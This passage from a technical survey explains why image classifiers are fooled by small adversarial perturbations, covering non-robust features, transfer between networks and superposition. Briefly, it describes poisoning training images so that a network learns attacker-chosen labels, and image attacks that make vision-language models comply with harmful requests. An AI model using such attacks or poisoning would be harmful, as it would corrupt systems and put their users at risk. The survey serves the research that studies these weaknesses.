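Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a model in which non-robust features arise because the classifier and the attacker measure distance differently. The inputs of class $y$ are normally distributed with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the maximum-likelihood classifier is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \operatorname{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\big).$$

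Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ amounts to measuring distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction. A short step therefore counts as long in a direction where the data hardly vary, whereas the attacker's L2 budget limits step length equally in all directions.

In an example with only two inputs, the first has class means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has class means of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The classifier's weights are then 4 and 250. An input at the mean of class 1 has a score of 4 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 29, and lowering the second input by 0.2 subtracts 50, which reverses the label. Yet the second input predicts the class very well on its own, with an error rate of about three in ten million, compared with 2.3% for the first.

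The decision boundary in this example is tilted in Tanay and Griffin's sense, because the weight vector is at 83° to the line joining the class means. They attributed strong tilting to overfitting, but here the most accurate classifier possible has a strongly tilted boundary.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, an attack raises the loss least when the data vary equally in every direction. The loss in this theorem measures how well the normal distributions fit the perturbed data, so it isn't the same as the number of wrong labels. For adversarial training they study a slightly simplified problem with a small L2 budget. Such training leaves the estimated means unchanged but replaces $\Sigma$ with

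$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The effect is to treat the low-variance directions as less reliable than they are.

If $1/\lambda$ is 0.01, the weights in the example become 3.7 and 8.2, and the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the means falls to 60°. The classifier now uses less of the real information in the inputs, so its accuracy on clean inputs drops from almost 100% to 99.2%, but its accuracy under an L2 attack of size 0.2 rises from almost zero to about 93%.

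Non-robust features don't always force a classifier to trade accuracy for robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a two-dimensional dataset for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Ordinary training instead finds an accurate but fragile one, which relies on a predictive feature it doesn't need.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

In a comment published alongside others in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, Nakkiran agreed that standard attacks find features, but showed that one can also construct adversarial examples that are only bugs.

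A standard targeted attack follows the gradient towards the target class, and this can add real evidence for that class. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, for instance, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. To avoid such evidence, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, and looked for perturbations that fooled the source network $f$ without fooling the others. His attack minimises

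$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image, $t$ is the target label and $y$ is the correct one. He then repeated the fixed version of the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 in L-infinity or 2.5 in L2. In the table, an attack succeeds on another network only if that network also gives the target label. The last two columns show the accuracy of a new network trained on the perturbed images.

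| Attack | Success on source network | Success on another network | New network, correct test labels | New network, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the source network nearly every time, but they hardly ever transferred to other networks. New networks trained on the perturbed images learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, and almost nothing that helped on clean images. The same network can have both this kind of vulnerability and the kind that Ilyas and colleagues found, around the same images.

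The low accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% don't prove that the perturbations contain no class information. The part of the loss that keeps the other ten networks correct also rewards adding evidence for the original class. In the relabelled dataset this evidence is paired with the wrong label, so it would further train the new classifier to label birds as cats. Nakkiran mentions another version of the attack that instead steps away from the ten networks' gradients towards the target class. It worked well for small budgets, but the version he used was easier to optimise at larger ones.

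The results for the standard attack also qualify the original finding. With the L-infinity budget, Nakkiran's new network scored higher on the shifted labels than on the correct ones, so the visible content had more influence than the perturbations. In the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the perturbations had much more influence than the visible content. How strongly a new network relies on the perturbations evidently depends on the attack, the budget and the training, although the new networks in both studies scored well above chance on the correct labels.

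Nakkiran also built a dataset whose classes have no fragile features under what he considers any reasonable definition. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10 pictures and are all black or all white, apart from a little pixel noise. 10% of them have the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 could then reverse the network's prediction for almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, as in Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white images.

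Engstrom and colleagues accept these results but argue that fixing the bugs will not be enough as long as networks also use features that an attacker can reverse. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone is responsible for them. The 2019 paper had already said in a footnote that vulnerability could have other causes. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes one such cause, overlap between the directions in which a network stores its features, and presents it as a complement to explanations based on the data.

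Nakkiran points out that the relabelling result has a practical consequence for security, since someone who can make invisible changes to every training image can corrupt a network without changing any labels. If each bird carries a perturbation towards "cat" but keeps the label "bird", the new network learns to associate the invisible cat pattern with "bird". By the symmetry of the labels, the network would then give 43.7% of clean test images the wrong label that the attacker chose for their class.

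### What the source network passes on

Wallace suggested in a *Distill* comment that the experiment may be a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues write that in his experiments, new networks could learn from wrongly labelled images even without adversarial perturbations. For example, a moderately accurate network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network trained on such mistakes would learn the same association, which is right often enough to help on the test set. In a more extreme case, a new network learned to recognise MNIST digits by training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing.

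Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new networks can't be copying weights, because the relabelling experiment works across architectures. They agree that one network may be passing features to another, but say that this is their own hypothesis, since the source network must have useful features to pass them on. If the source network's sensitivity came only from patterns that don't generalise, the new networks would not generalise either.

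Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove how this kind of teaching works for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the training images $x_n$, with labels $y_n$, are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long training, the source network's decision boundary is then flat, and its label is the sign of

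$$F(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n\, x_n^\top z,$$

where every $\lambda_n$ is positive. The most effective perturbation runs along $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, or against it, depending on the target. It looks like noise but is a weighted sum of all the training images, much like the perturbation in Vardi and colleagues' theorem.

A new network trained on the perturbed images with targets $t_n$ also has a flat boundary, given by

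$$F_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n\, x_n^\top z}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \epsilon\, \frac{F(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|_2},$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's own weights on the images. The fraction with the targets $t_n$ comes from the pictures and their wrong labels, and the part multiplied by ε is a copy of the source network's score. If the targets are random, the contributions from the pictures largely cancel out. With enough images, the copy therefore decides the label for most inputs, except those that closely resemble a few of the training images.

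The proof limits the perturbations to a length that shrinks as the training set grows, a stricter limit than people use in practice. Its main result on natural images also covers only random targets, so it doesn't explain why the version with fixed targets works.

The argument holds even if the source network has learned nothing true. Kumano and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with a source network trained on randomly labelled noise points in 10,000 dimensions. They added its perturbations to 10,000 new noise points and trained a new network on those. The new network had never seen the original points, but it gave 99% of them the same labels the source network had learned. Without the perturbations, it matched about 50% of them. Random labels contain no pattern that could hold for new points, so the perturbations must have passed on what the source network had memorised.

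On CIFAR-10, the perturbations must pass on something that generalises, because neither network has seen the test images and so memorised labels can't explain the result. Kumano and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network, a WideResNet, and got similar accuracy in the fixed version. They also ran it on the MNIST sets and with the perturbations placed on images of random noise, which contain no visible objects. The table gives the clean test accuracy for L2 perturbations.

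| Training images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images, random targets | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| Natural images, fixed targets | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| Noise images, random targets | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |

Networks trained on perturbed noise learned something about digits and clothing but nothing about CIFAR-10 photographs. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for features learned from it to carry over. The failure also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a perturbation made for one image works only in combination with that image. Perturbations confined to a few pixels also worked on natural CIFAR-10 images, giving 54.9% accuracy with random targets but only 16.8% with fixed ones.

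In a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki drop the assumption of perpendicular images and allow any data distribution. They study very wide networks, whose individual weights hardly change during training. A perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on images that tend to activate the same hidden units as the attacked image. They prove that the new network will label an input as the source network does if two simplified scores, one for each network, are both far enough from zero and have the same sign.

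Requiring the signs to match nearly assumes the conclusion, although one can check this condition from the data without training either network. The guarantee also needs a width that grows with the square of the input dimension, a square that exceeds nine million for CIFAR-10. In the experiments with normally distributed data, about 100 hidden units were enough. Like the earlier theorem, this one is about whether the new network agrees with the source network, not whether either classifies correctly.

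Ilyas and colleagues trained both the source network and the new one to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the features under other training objectives and found them far less useful. This suggests that the features' usefulness depends partly on how the network learns, and that they are not general-purpose descriptions of what the photographs show. The finding doesn't overturn the relabelling result, because the features still help a network trained to predict labels.

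Testing a network's perturbations on a very different kind of classifier is another way to look for information that doesn't depend on that network. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) does this on CIFAR-10 with classifiers that use hand-designed summaries of the edges in an image. Perturbations computed on VGG16, a deep network, reduced these classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, so they changed something that simple edge measurements also detect. The lower accuracy doesn't show that the perturbations added evidence for another class, because they could also have reduced accuracy by obscuring evidence for the correct one.

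## Why one network's adversarial examples fool another

A perturbation computed on one network often fools another that started from different random weights, even though the two networks rarely end up with the same weights. The explanations covered so far differ on when this should happen. If a network is fragile because of random initial weights that training left in place, perturbations computed on it should fail on a network that started from different weights. If the cause is memorised quirks of the training images, perturbations should transfer only between networks trained on those images. They should transfer more widely if the cause is patterns found throughout the data, and mainly between networks of similar design if the cause is the architecture.

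The MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues helps distinguish between some of these predictions. Perturbations transferred even to a network trained on different images, so quirks specific to one network can't be the whole explanation. They transferred better to a network trained on the same images but with a different architecture, so the choice of images mattered more than the architecture. However, transfer alone doesn't show whether two networks share a pattern that predicts the class or a sensitivity that doesn't help classification.

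An adversarial example can fool a second network even if the two networks' boundaries are only partly aligned, provided that the attacker goes well past the first boundary. Suppose the second network has a flat boundary at distance $r_2$ from the input. If the attacker moves at 60° to the shortest path to that boundary, the step needed to cross it is only twice $r_2$, compared with about 28 times $r_2$ for a typical random direction in the 784 dimensions of MNIST.

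### Counting shared directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to count the separate directions that fool two networks. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at an image, ε the L2 budget, and γ the rise in loss needed to change the label. They looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations of length ε as possible that each raise the loss by at least γ. If the loss is linear, each perturbation must have a component of at least $\gamma/\epsilon$ of $g$ along it. The squares of these components can't add up to more than $\|g\|_2^2$, so the number of perturbations is at most

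$$k = \left(\frac{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}{\gamma}\right)^2,$$

rounded down and capped at the number of dimensions. One can reach this number by tilting every perturbation towards the gradient by the same angle.

They tested the perturbations on pairs of MNIST networks with a budget of 5, a root-mean-square change of about 46 grey levels. This is far larger than the smallest perturbations that fool such networks. The table gives the average number of perpendicular directions per image and the success rate of perturbations drawn at random from the space these directions span.

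| Network pair | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second | Random perturbations, first network | Random perturbations, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The paper's abstract highlights about 25 shared dimensions, but that result comes from the fully connected pair. The convolutional networks, which are closer to the ones people use for photographs, shared only about two.

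Even for the fully connected pair, the 25 directions are not separate weaknesses. A linear classifier responds to a single direction, its weight vector. If its boundary is 1 away from an image and the budget is 5, the formula still gives $5^2 = 25$ perpendicular perturbations, each with a component along the weight vector just large enough to reach the boundary. The count therefore depends heavily on how large the budget is relative to the distance to the boundary.

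Paiton and colleagues also point out that Tramèr and colleagues clipped the perturbed images to the legal range of pixel values, which changes the perturbations' directions. In a check on 100 MNIST images, no two of the clipped perturbations were exactly perpendicular, so the number of independent directions is uncertain. Paiton and colleagues' own search avoids clipping and still finds nearby boundaries in many perpendicular directions, but it covers only one network at a time, so it doesn't show how many of those directions networks share.

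### The gap between two boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two classifiers' boundaries, a measurement that doesn't depend on the count. They moved from each test image in a straight line until the first classifier's label changed, did the same for the second classifier, and took the difference between the two distances. They used three directions: towards the nearest test image of another class, an adversarial example, and a random point with a different label. The classifiers were a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network.

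For most pairs and all three kinds of line, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. Along the adversarial direction between two neural networks, the first boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the gap was 0.32. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop a perturbation of length 5. Gaps along adversarial directions were much larger when the SVM was the first classifier. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because their SVM trains a separate classifier for each digit, which poses a different problem for the attack.

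The classifiers' boundaries are close to each other along ordinary and random lines as well as adversarial ones, so the similarity extends beyond the places that attacks find. One would expect this if the classifiers had learned much the same division of the input space from the same data.

### A perturbation made without a network

To test the role of the data more directly, Tramèr and colleagues computed a perturbation from the images alone, without using any classifier's gradient. They averaged the MNIST images of 3s and of 7s, then shifted each digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The perturbation therefore could not depend on the quirks of any particular classifier.

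The same change to the digit images fooled four different classifiers. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. People could still read the digits, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit. A similar change also worked on Android apps described by 1,000 yes-or-no features, where altering fewer than ten features reduced a linear malware detector's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

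The universal perturbation in Vardi and colleagues' theorem lies along much the same direction. Some transfer can therefore be explained simply by accurate classifiers responding to the difference between the class averages. But three quarters of the perturbed digits did not fool the convolutional network, so this difference explains much less of its vulnerability.

### A task on which transfer fails

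Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which two fragile classifiers trained on the same images have unrelated weaknesses. Linear and quadratic models of the 3s and 7s normally share adversarial examples more than 60% of the time. The group then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

In these images, the sign of the product of two pixels identifies the digit perfectly, but neither pixel predicts the class by itself. A linear model therefore ignores both pixels, while a quadratic model can multiply them. After training, both models were still easy to fool. The usual gradient perturbation fooled the linear model, and a change that reversed the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one. Neither change fooled the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

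Vulnerability therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, even when both models are trained on the same data. The models must also learn the same patterns, which depends on what kind of function each can represent. Nor does a failure to transfer show that a perturbation exploits a quirk of a single network. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations may do so, but in the two-pixel example the product of the pixels predicts the class perfectly, and attacks on it don't transfer either.

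### Perturbations from robust networks

If networks share robust features more than fragile ones, perturbations computed on a robust network should transfer better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, as part of a larger argument about non-robust features. They think many of these features respond to small pieces of patterns that people also recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of a dog, rather than to unrelated artefacts of the dataset.

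To test whether robust and non-robust features are related, researchers trained classifiers as in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on images filtered through an adversarially trained network. The classifiers should have learned mainly non-robust features, but only robust features should remain useful on the filtered images. If the two kinds were unrelated, the classifiers should do no better than chance.

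With random targets, they scored 21 to 23% on the filtered CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%, but robust feature leakage could explain part of this. With fixed targets, which control for leakage, they scored only 11 to 14%. The evidence is stronger for ImageNet-9, a set of nine animal classes, where they scored 22 to 24% with fixed targets against a chance level of 11%. Both results depend on the filter having removed every fragile pattern that is unrelated to the robust ones.

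To test how widely networks share features, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified test images that other networks had filtered. It classified 58.3% correctly when the filtering network was another ordinary ResNet-50, and 79.9% when the filtering network had trained against perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1/16. Accuracy fell to 56.3% when that limit was 1. Training for slight robustness seems to favour features that other networks also use, while training for greater robustness seems to remove some of them.

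Springer and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50s with different degrees of robustness and tested them on ordinary networks with other architectures. When any wrong label counted as success, slight robustness in the source network helped a little and more robustness hurt. When success required a particular wrong label, perturbations from an ordinary network mostly failed, and those from a slightly robust network did much better. This targeted result is more informative about shared features. A perturbation can cause some error merely by obscuring the correct class, but to produce a chosen label it must contain something that the second network also uses as evidence for that label.

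Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ran a larger test on ImageNet that included vision transformers, a newer architecture that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They computed perturbations of up to 16/255 in L-infinity on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

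| Perturbations computed on | Accuracy of ordinary networks | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The advantage is modest against ordinary networks and very large against other adversarially trained ones. The advantage also appeared when the two networks had different architectures. Awad and colleagues infer that adversarial training leads different networks to learn similar features and therefore to share a weakness. As in the experiments of Springer and colleagues, the data and the training method explain more of the pattern than the quirks of any single network do.

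### Joint action within a perturbation

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the pixels of a perturbation have to act together, using a measure from cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide a reward among players who earned it together. The players are the $n$ parts of a perturbation. For any set $S$ of parts, the reward $v(S)$ is the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class when the attacker applies only those parts. The network is wrong when $v(S)$ is positive.

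The Shapley value of part $i$ is its fair share of the total reward,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \Omega \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where Ω is the set of all parts. In words: add the parts one at a time, note how much the reward changes when part $i$ joins, and average this over every possible order. The interaction between parts $i$ and $j$ is the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present, minus its value when $j$ is always absent. With only two parts, this is

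$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

In a hypothetical example, an image's correct class leads by 3, so $v(\emptyset) = -3$. The first part of a perturbation alone reduces the lead to 2, and the second alone reduces it to 2.5, so neither fools the network by itself. Together they put a wrong class ahead by 1. The first part adds 1 if it comes first and 3.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.25. The second part adds 0.5 or 3, so its value is 1.75. The two values sum to the total change of 4. The parts' separate effects sum to only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the interaction is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

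Computing the interaction for one pair in a large perturbation means trying an enormous number of subsets, but the average over all pairs has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big].$$

It compares what each part adds when it comes last with what it adds when it comes first.

Wang and colleagues computed perturbations of equal L2 length on two ResNets and two DenseNets, using many attack settings, and tested the perturbations from each family on the other. For every pair of networks, the settings that produced stronger average interaction also produced weaker transfer. Each data point averages all the test images, so the correlation holds across attack settings, not individual images. A third factor could explain the correlation, such as how closely an attack fits the network it runs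 on. But penalising interaction during the attack improved transfer significantly, which makes a causal link more likely.

Joint action among pixels differs from shared attack directions. For a linear score, every attack uses the weight vector, and the interaction between pixels is always zero because their effects add. Two linear classifiers with the same weights therefore share all their adversarial examples without any joint action. In the task with the two altered pixels, by contrast, the effect of changing one pixel's sign depends entirely on whether the other has changed too.

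A direction that many images share can also involve joint action between pixels. Suppose that a pattern contributes $s^2$ to a class score, as in the symmetrical curves of Jetley and colleagues, and that two pixels each add 1 to $s$. Starting from $s = 0$, each pixel alone raises the score by 1, and both together raise it by 4, so the interaction is $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$.

The perturbations that transfer best are those whose pixels come closest to acting separately. If "cooperative" meant that pixels act jointly, these results would be evidence against cooperation as an explanation of transfer.

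### Shared inputs and private representations

Networks can give inputs the same labels while representing them differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters for transfer. Suppose one network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation, a vector of $H$ numbers. A second network rotates the representation and rotates $w$ to match, so it computes the same function. Any perturbation of the input then changes both networks' outputs in the same way.

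A perturbation added to the internal representation usually doesn't. If the rotation $Q$ is random, the most effective perturbation for the first network has an effect on the second that is smaller by a factor of

$$\frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|_2^2},$$

which typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{H}$. For 512 units this is about 0.04, and half the time the effect has the wrong sign.

Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the CIFAR-10 images worked about as well on new networks as on the ones used to compute them. Perturbations of the internal layers worked much less well on new networks, though they occasionally succeeded at the first layer. The random seed therefore changes a network's internal coordinates much more than its response to the input.

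Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, seemed to be an exception. Two groups reported in 2024 that images optimised to make one such model comply with harmful requests did not work on others, although adversarial text often did. Gupta and colleagues studied models in which an adapter converts the output of a vision network into vectors that a language model can process. These vectors differed greatly between models, and perturbations applied after the adapter did transfer. They conclude that an image acts like a perturbation of the internal representation in these models.

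But an image is an input to the whole model, so by their own argument, two models that responded to all images in the same way would be fooled by the same image perturbations. The failures to transfer therefore show that the models respond differently to perturbed images, plausibly because of their adapters, even if they describe ordinary images similarly.

Later results fit this reading. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that perturbations aimed at a particular output transfer notably better between models with similar vision networks, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and that transfer varies drastically between other pairs. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes its image attacks on frontier multimodal models as highly transferable, so attacks on at least some current models do transfer well.

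## How networks store features, and what attacks do to them

Two networks can respond to images in much the same way even if their internal coordinates differ. An attack's effect inside a network depends on how the network's layers represent learned features.

The activations of a layer with $n$ units form a point in $n$-dimensional space. Many researchers think that a layer represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space. The more strongly an input shows the feature, the further the activations move in that direction. The space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may use many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it fits them in by using directions that are not all perpendicular to each other.

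### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has two units and stores three features along vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The product $v_i^\top v_j$ of any two of them is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the activations are $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$. Later layers can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto its vector:

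$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i = a_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne j} a_i.$$

Each feature's reading is its own strength plus interference from the other two. Raising one feature's strength by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each.

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the output is exactly right. If two features are present, each reads as 0.5, and if all three are present, every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning most are absent from most inputs.

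An attacker can produce combinations of features that natural inputs rarely contain. For example, a network might store about 100 features in 50 dimensions, so that each pair overlaps by about 0.1, some positively and some negatively. A natural image that contains three other features changes the reading of a given feature by at most 0.3, and the network can learn to ignore values that small by using a threshold. But an attacker can raise the reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 by shifting every other feature by only 0.05 in whichever direction increases it. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about small changes to pixels adding up.

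For an L2 budget of ε, measured across the feature strengths, the largest possible change in a reading is

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (v_j^\top v_i)^2},$$

where the sum includes the feature itself. If $K$ vectors are spread as evenly as possible over $n$ dimensions, the sum equals $K/n$. It is 1.5 for the three features in two dimensions. The attacker's leverage therefore grows with the number of features per dimension.

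### Toy models of superposition

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced small networks in which superposition can be measured exactly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version with 100 input features and 20 hidden units. It computes $h = Wx$ and then tries to reconstruct the input as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

with training that minimises the squared error. Each column of $W$ is the vector of one feature. Stored features have vectors of about length 1, so the sum of all the squared weights, divided by the number of hidden units, gives the number of features per dimension. When the features are sparse, the network packs in more of them, because the occasional interference costs less than leaving features out. More training data would not change that.

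Elhage and colleagues attacked their models with perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) reports that the models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. These networks don't classify anything, so vulnerability here means the increase in reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with the same kind of attack and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension.

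They then ran three experiments to test whether superposition causes vulnerability. In one, they trained 30 toy models on data in which each feature's chance of being present ranged from 100% down to 10%, and attacked them with a single gradient step. Sparser data led to more superposition and more vulnerability, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

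Sparsity changes both the test inputs and how the network stores features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer active ReLUs for a gradient attack to use.

Another experiment kept the data the same but trained the models adversarially, with a loss that gave equal weight to clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones, and in one example pair, the average interference between features was about half as large in the adversarially trained model. They were also often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others, so the number of features per dimension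 isn't enough to determine vulnerability.

The remaining experiment used ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one normally and the others adversarially with increasing L2 budgets. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers often treat those directions as the network's features. With the number of active directions fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error.

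Gorton and Lewis take the smaller reconstruction errors as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another cause. But activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the network's features overlap.

In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 dictionary directions were active for clean images and 351 for images attacked with projected gradient descent. This fits the idea that attacks work by disturbing many features at once. But for the fast gradient sign method the count was 128, almost the same as for clean images. A high count could also mean that describing unusual activations takes more directions, because the dictionary was built to describe ordinary ones.

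The toy models, which were built to show superposition, support a causal link between superposition and vulnerability to attack. For ResNet18, the evidence shows only that adversarial training changes something related to superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much it contributes to vulnerability.

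### The best attack on overlapping classes

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied networks that classify in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their toy task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input to $h = W_e x$, with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and computes each class score as $w_c^\top h$. Their first proposition says that the L2 perturbation that most increases the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ is proportional to

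$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

This is the gradient of the score difference, as for any linear classifier. During training, the column of $W_e$ for each piece of evidence becomes nearly parallel to the vector $w_c$ of its class, so the attack changes that evidence in proportion to $w_c^\top(w_k - w_j)$. If the class vectors were perpendicular and equally long, only the evidence for classes $j$ and $k$ would change. When they overlap, as they do in superposition, the attack can also use evidence for other classes.

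Suppose that four classes share two dimensions, with vectors pointing right, up, left and down. The network's score for "right" is then the evidence for right minus the evidence for left, and its score for "up" is the evidence for up minus the evidence for down. If an input has evidence of 1 for right, 0.8 for up, 0 for left and 0.1 for down, "right" wins by 1 to 0.7. Following the formula, the attacker lowers the evidence for right and down and raises it for up and left, all by the same amount. With changes of 0.09, the evidence becomes 0.91 for right, 0.89 for up, 0.09 for left and 0.01 for down. Right still has the most evidence, but its score is now 0.82 and the score for up is 0.88, so the network gives the wrong label.

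The same attack fails on the three vectors at 120 degrees. Evidence for the third class lowers the scores of the other two equally, so it can't change which of them is higher. Overlap helps someone attack a classifier only when it affects the competing classes differently. Stevinson and colleagues make a similar point with two networks that both compress their inputs to two dimensions but arrange three vectors differently in that plane. The third class plays a large part in an attack from the first class to the second in one network, but no part in the other.

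In the toy networks, perturbations found by projected gradient descent pointed almost exactly in the direction the formula predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is close to guaranteed in a linear network, so it confirms the calculation more than the explanation. Changing the amount of superposition tests the explanation better. With as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The table gives robust accuracy as they added more classes.

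| Size of the compressed layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't explain the pattern, although adding classes also narrows the margins between them, which could reduce robustness by itself. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%.

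### Shared layouts and transfer

Stevinson and colleagues' second proposition, on the transfer of attacks between networks, is that if one network's feature vectors are a rotated or mirrored copy of another's, the best attacks on the two networks are identical. This is because the two networks compute the same function of the input, as in Gupta and colleagues' example of a rotated representation.

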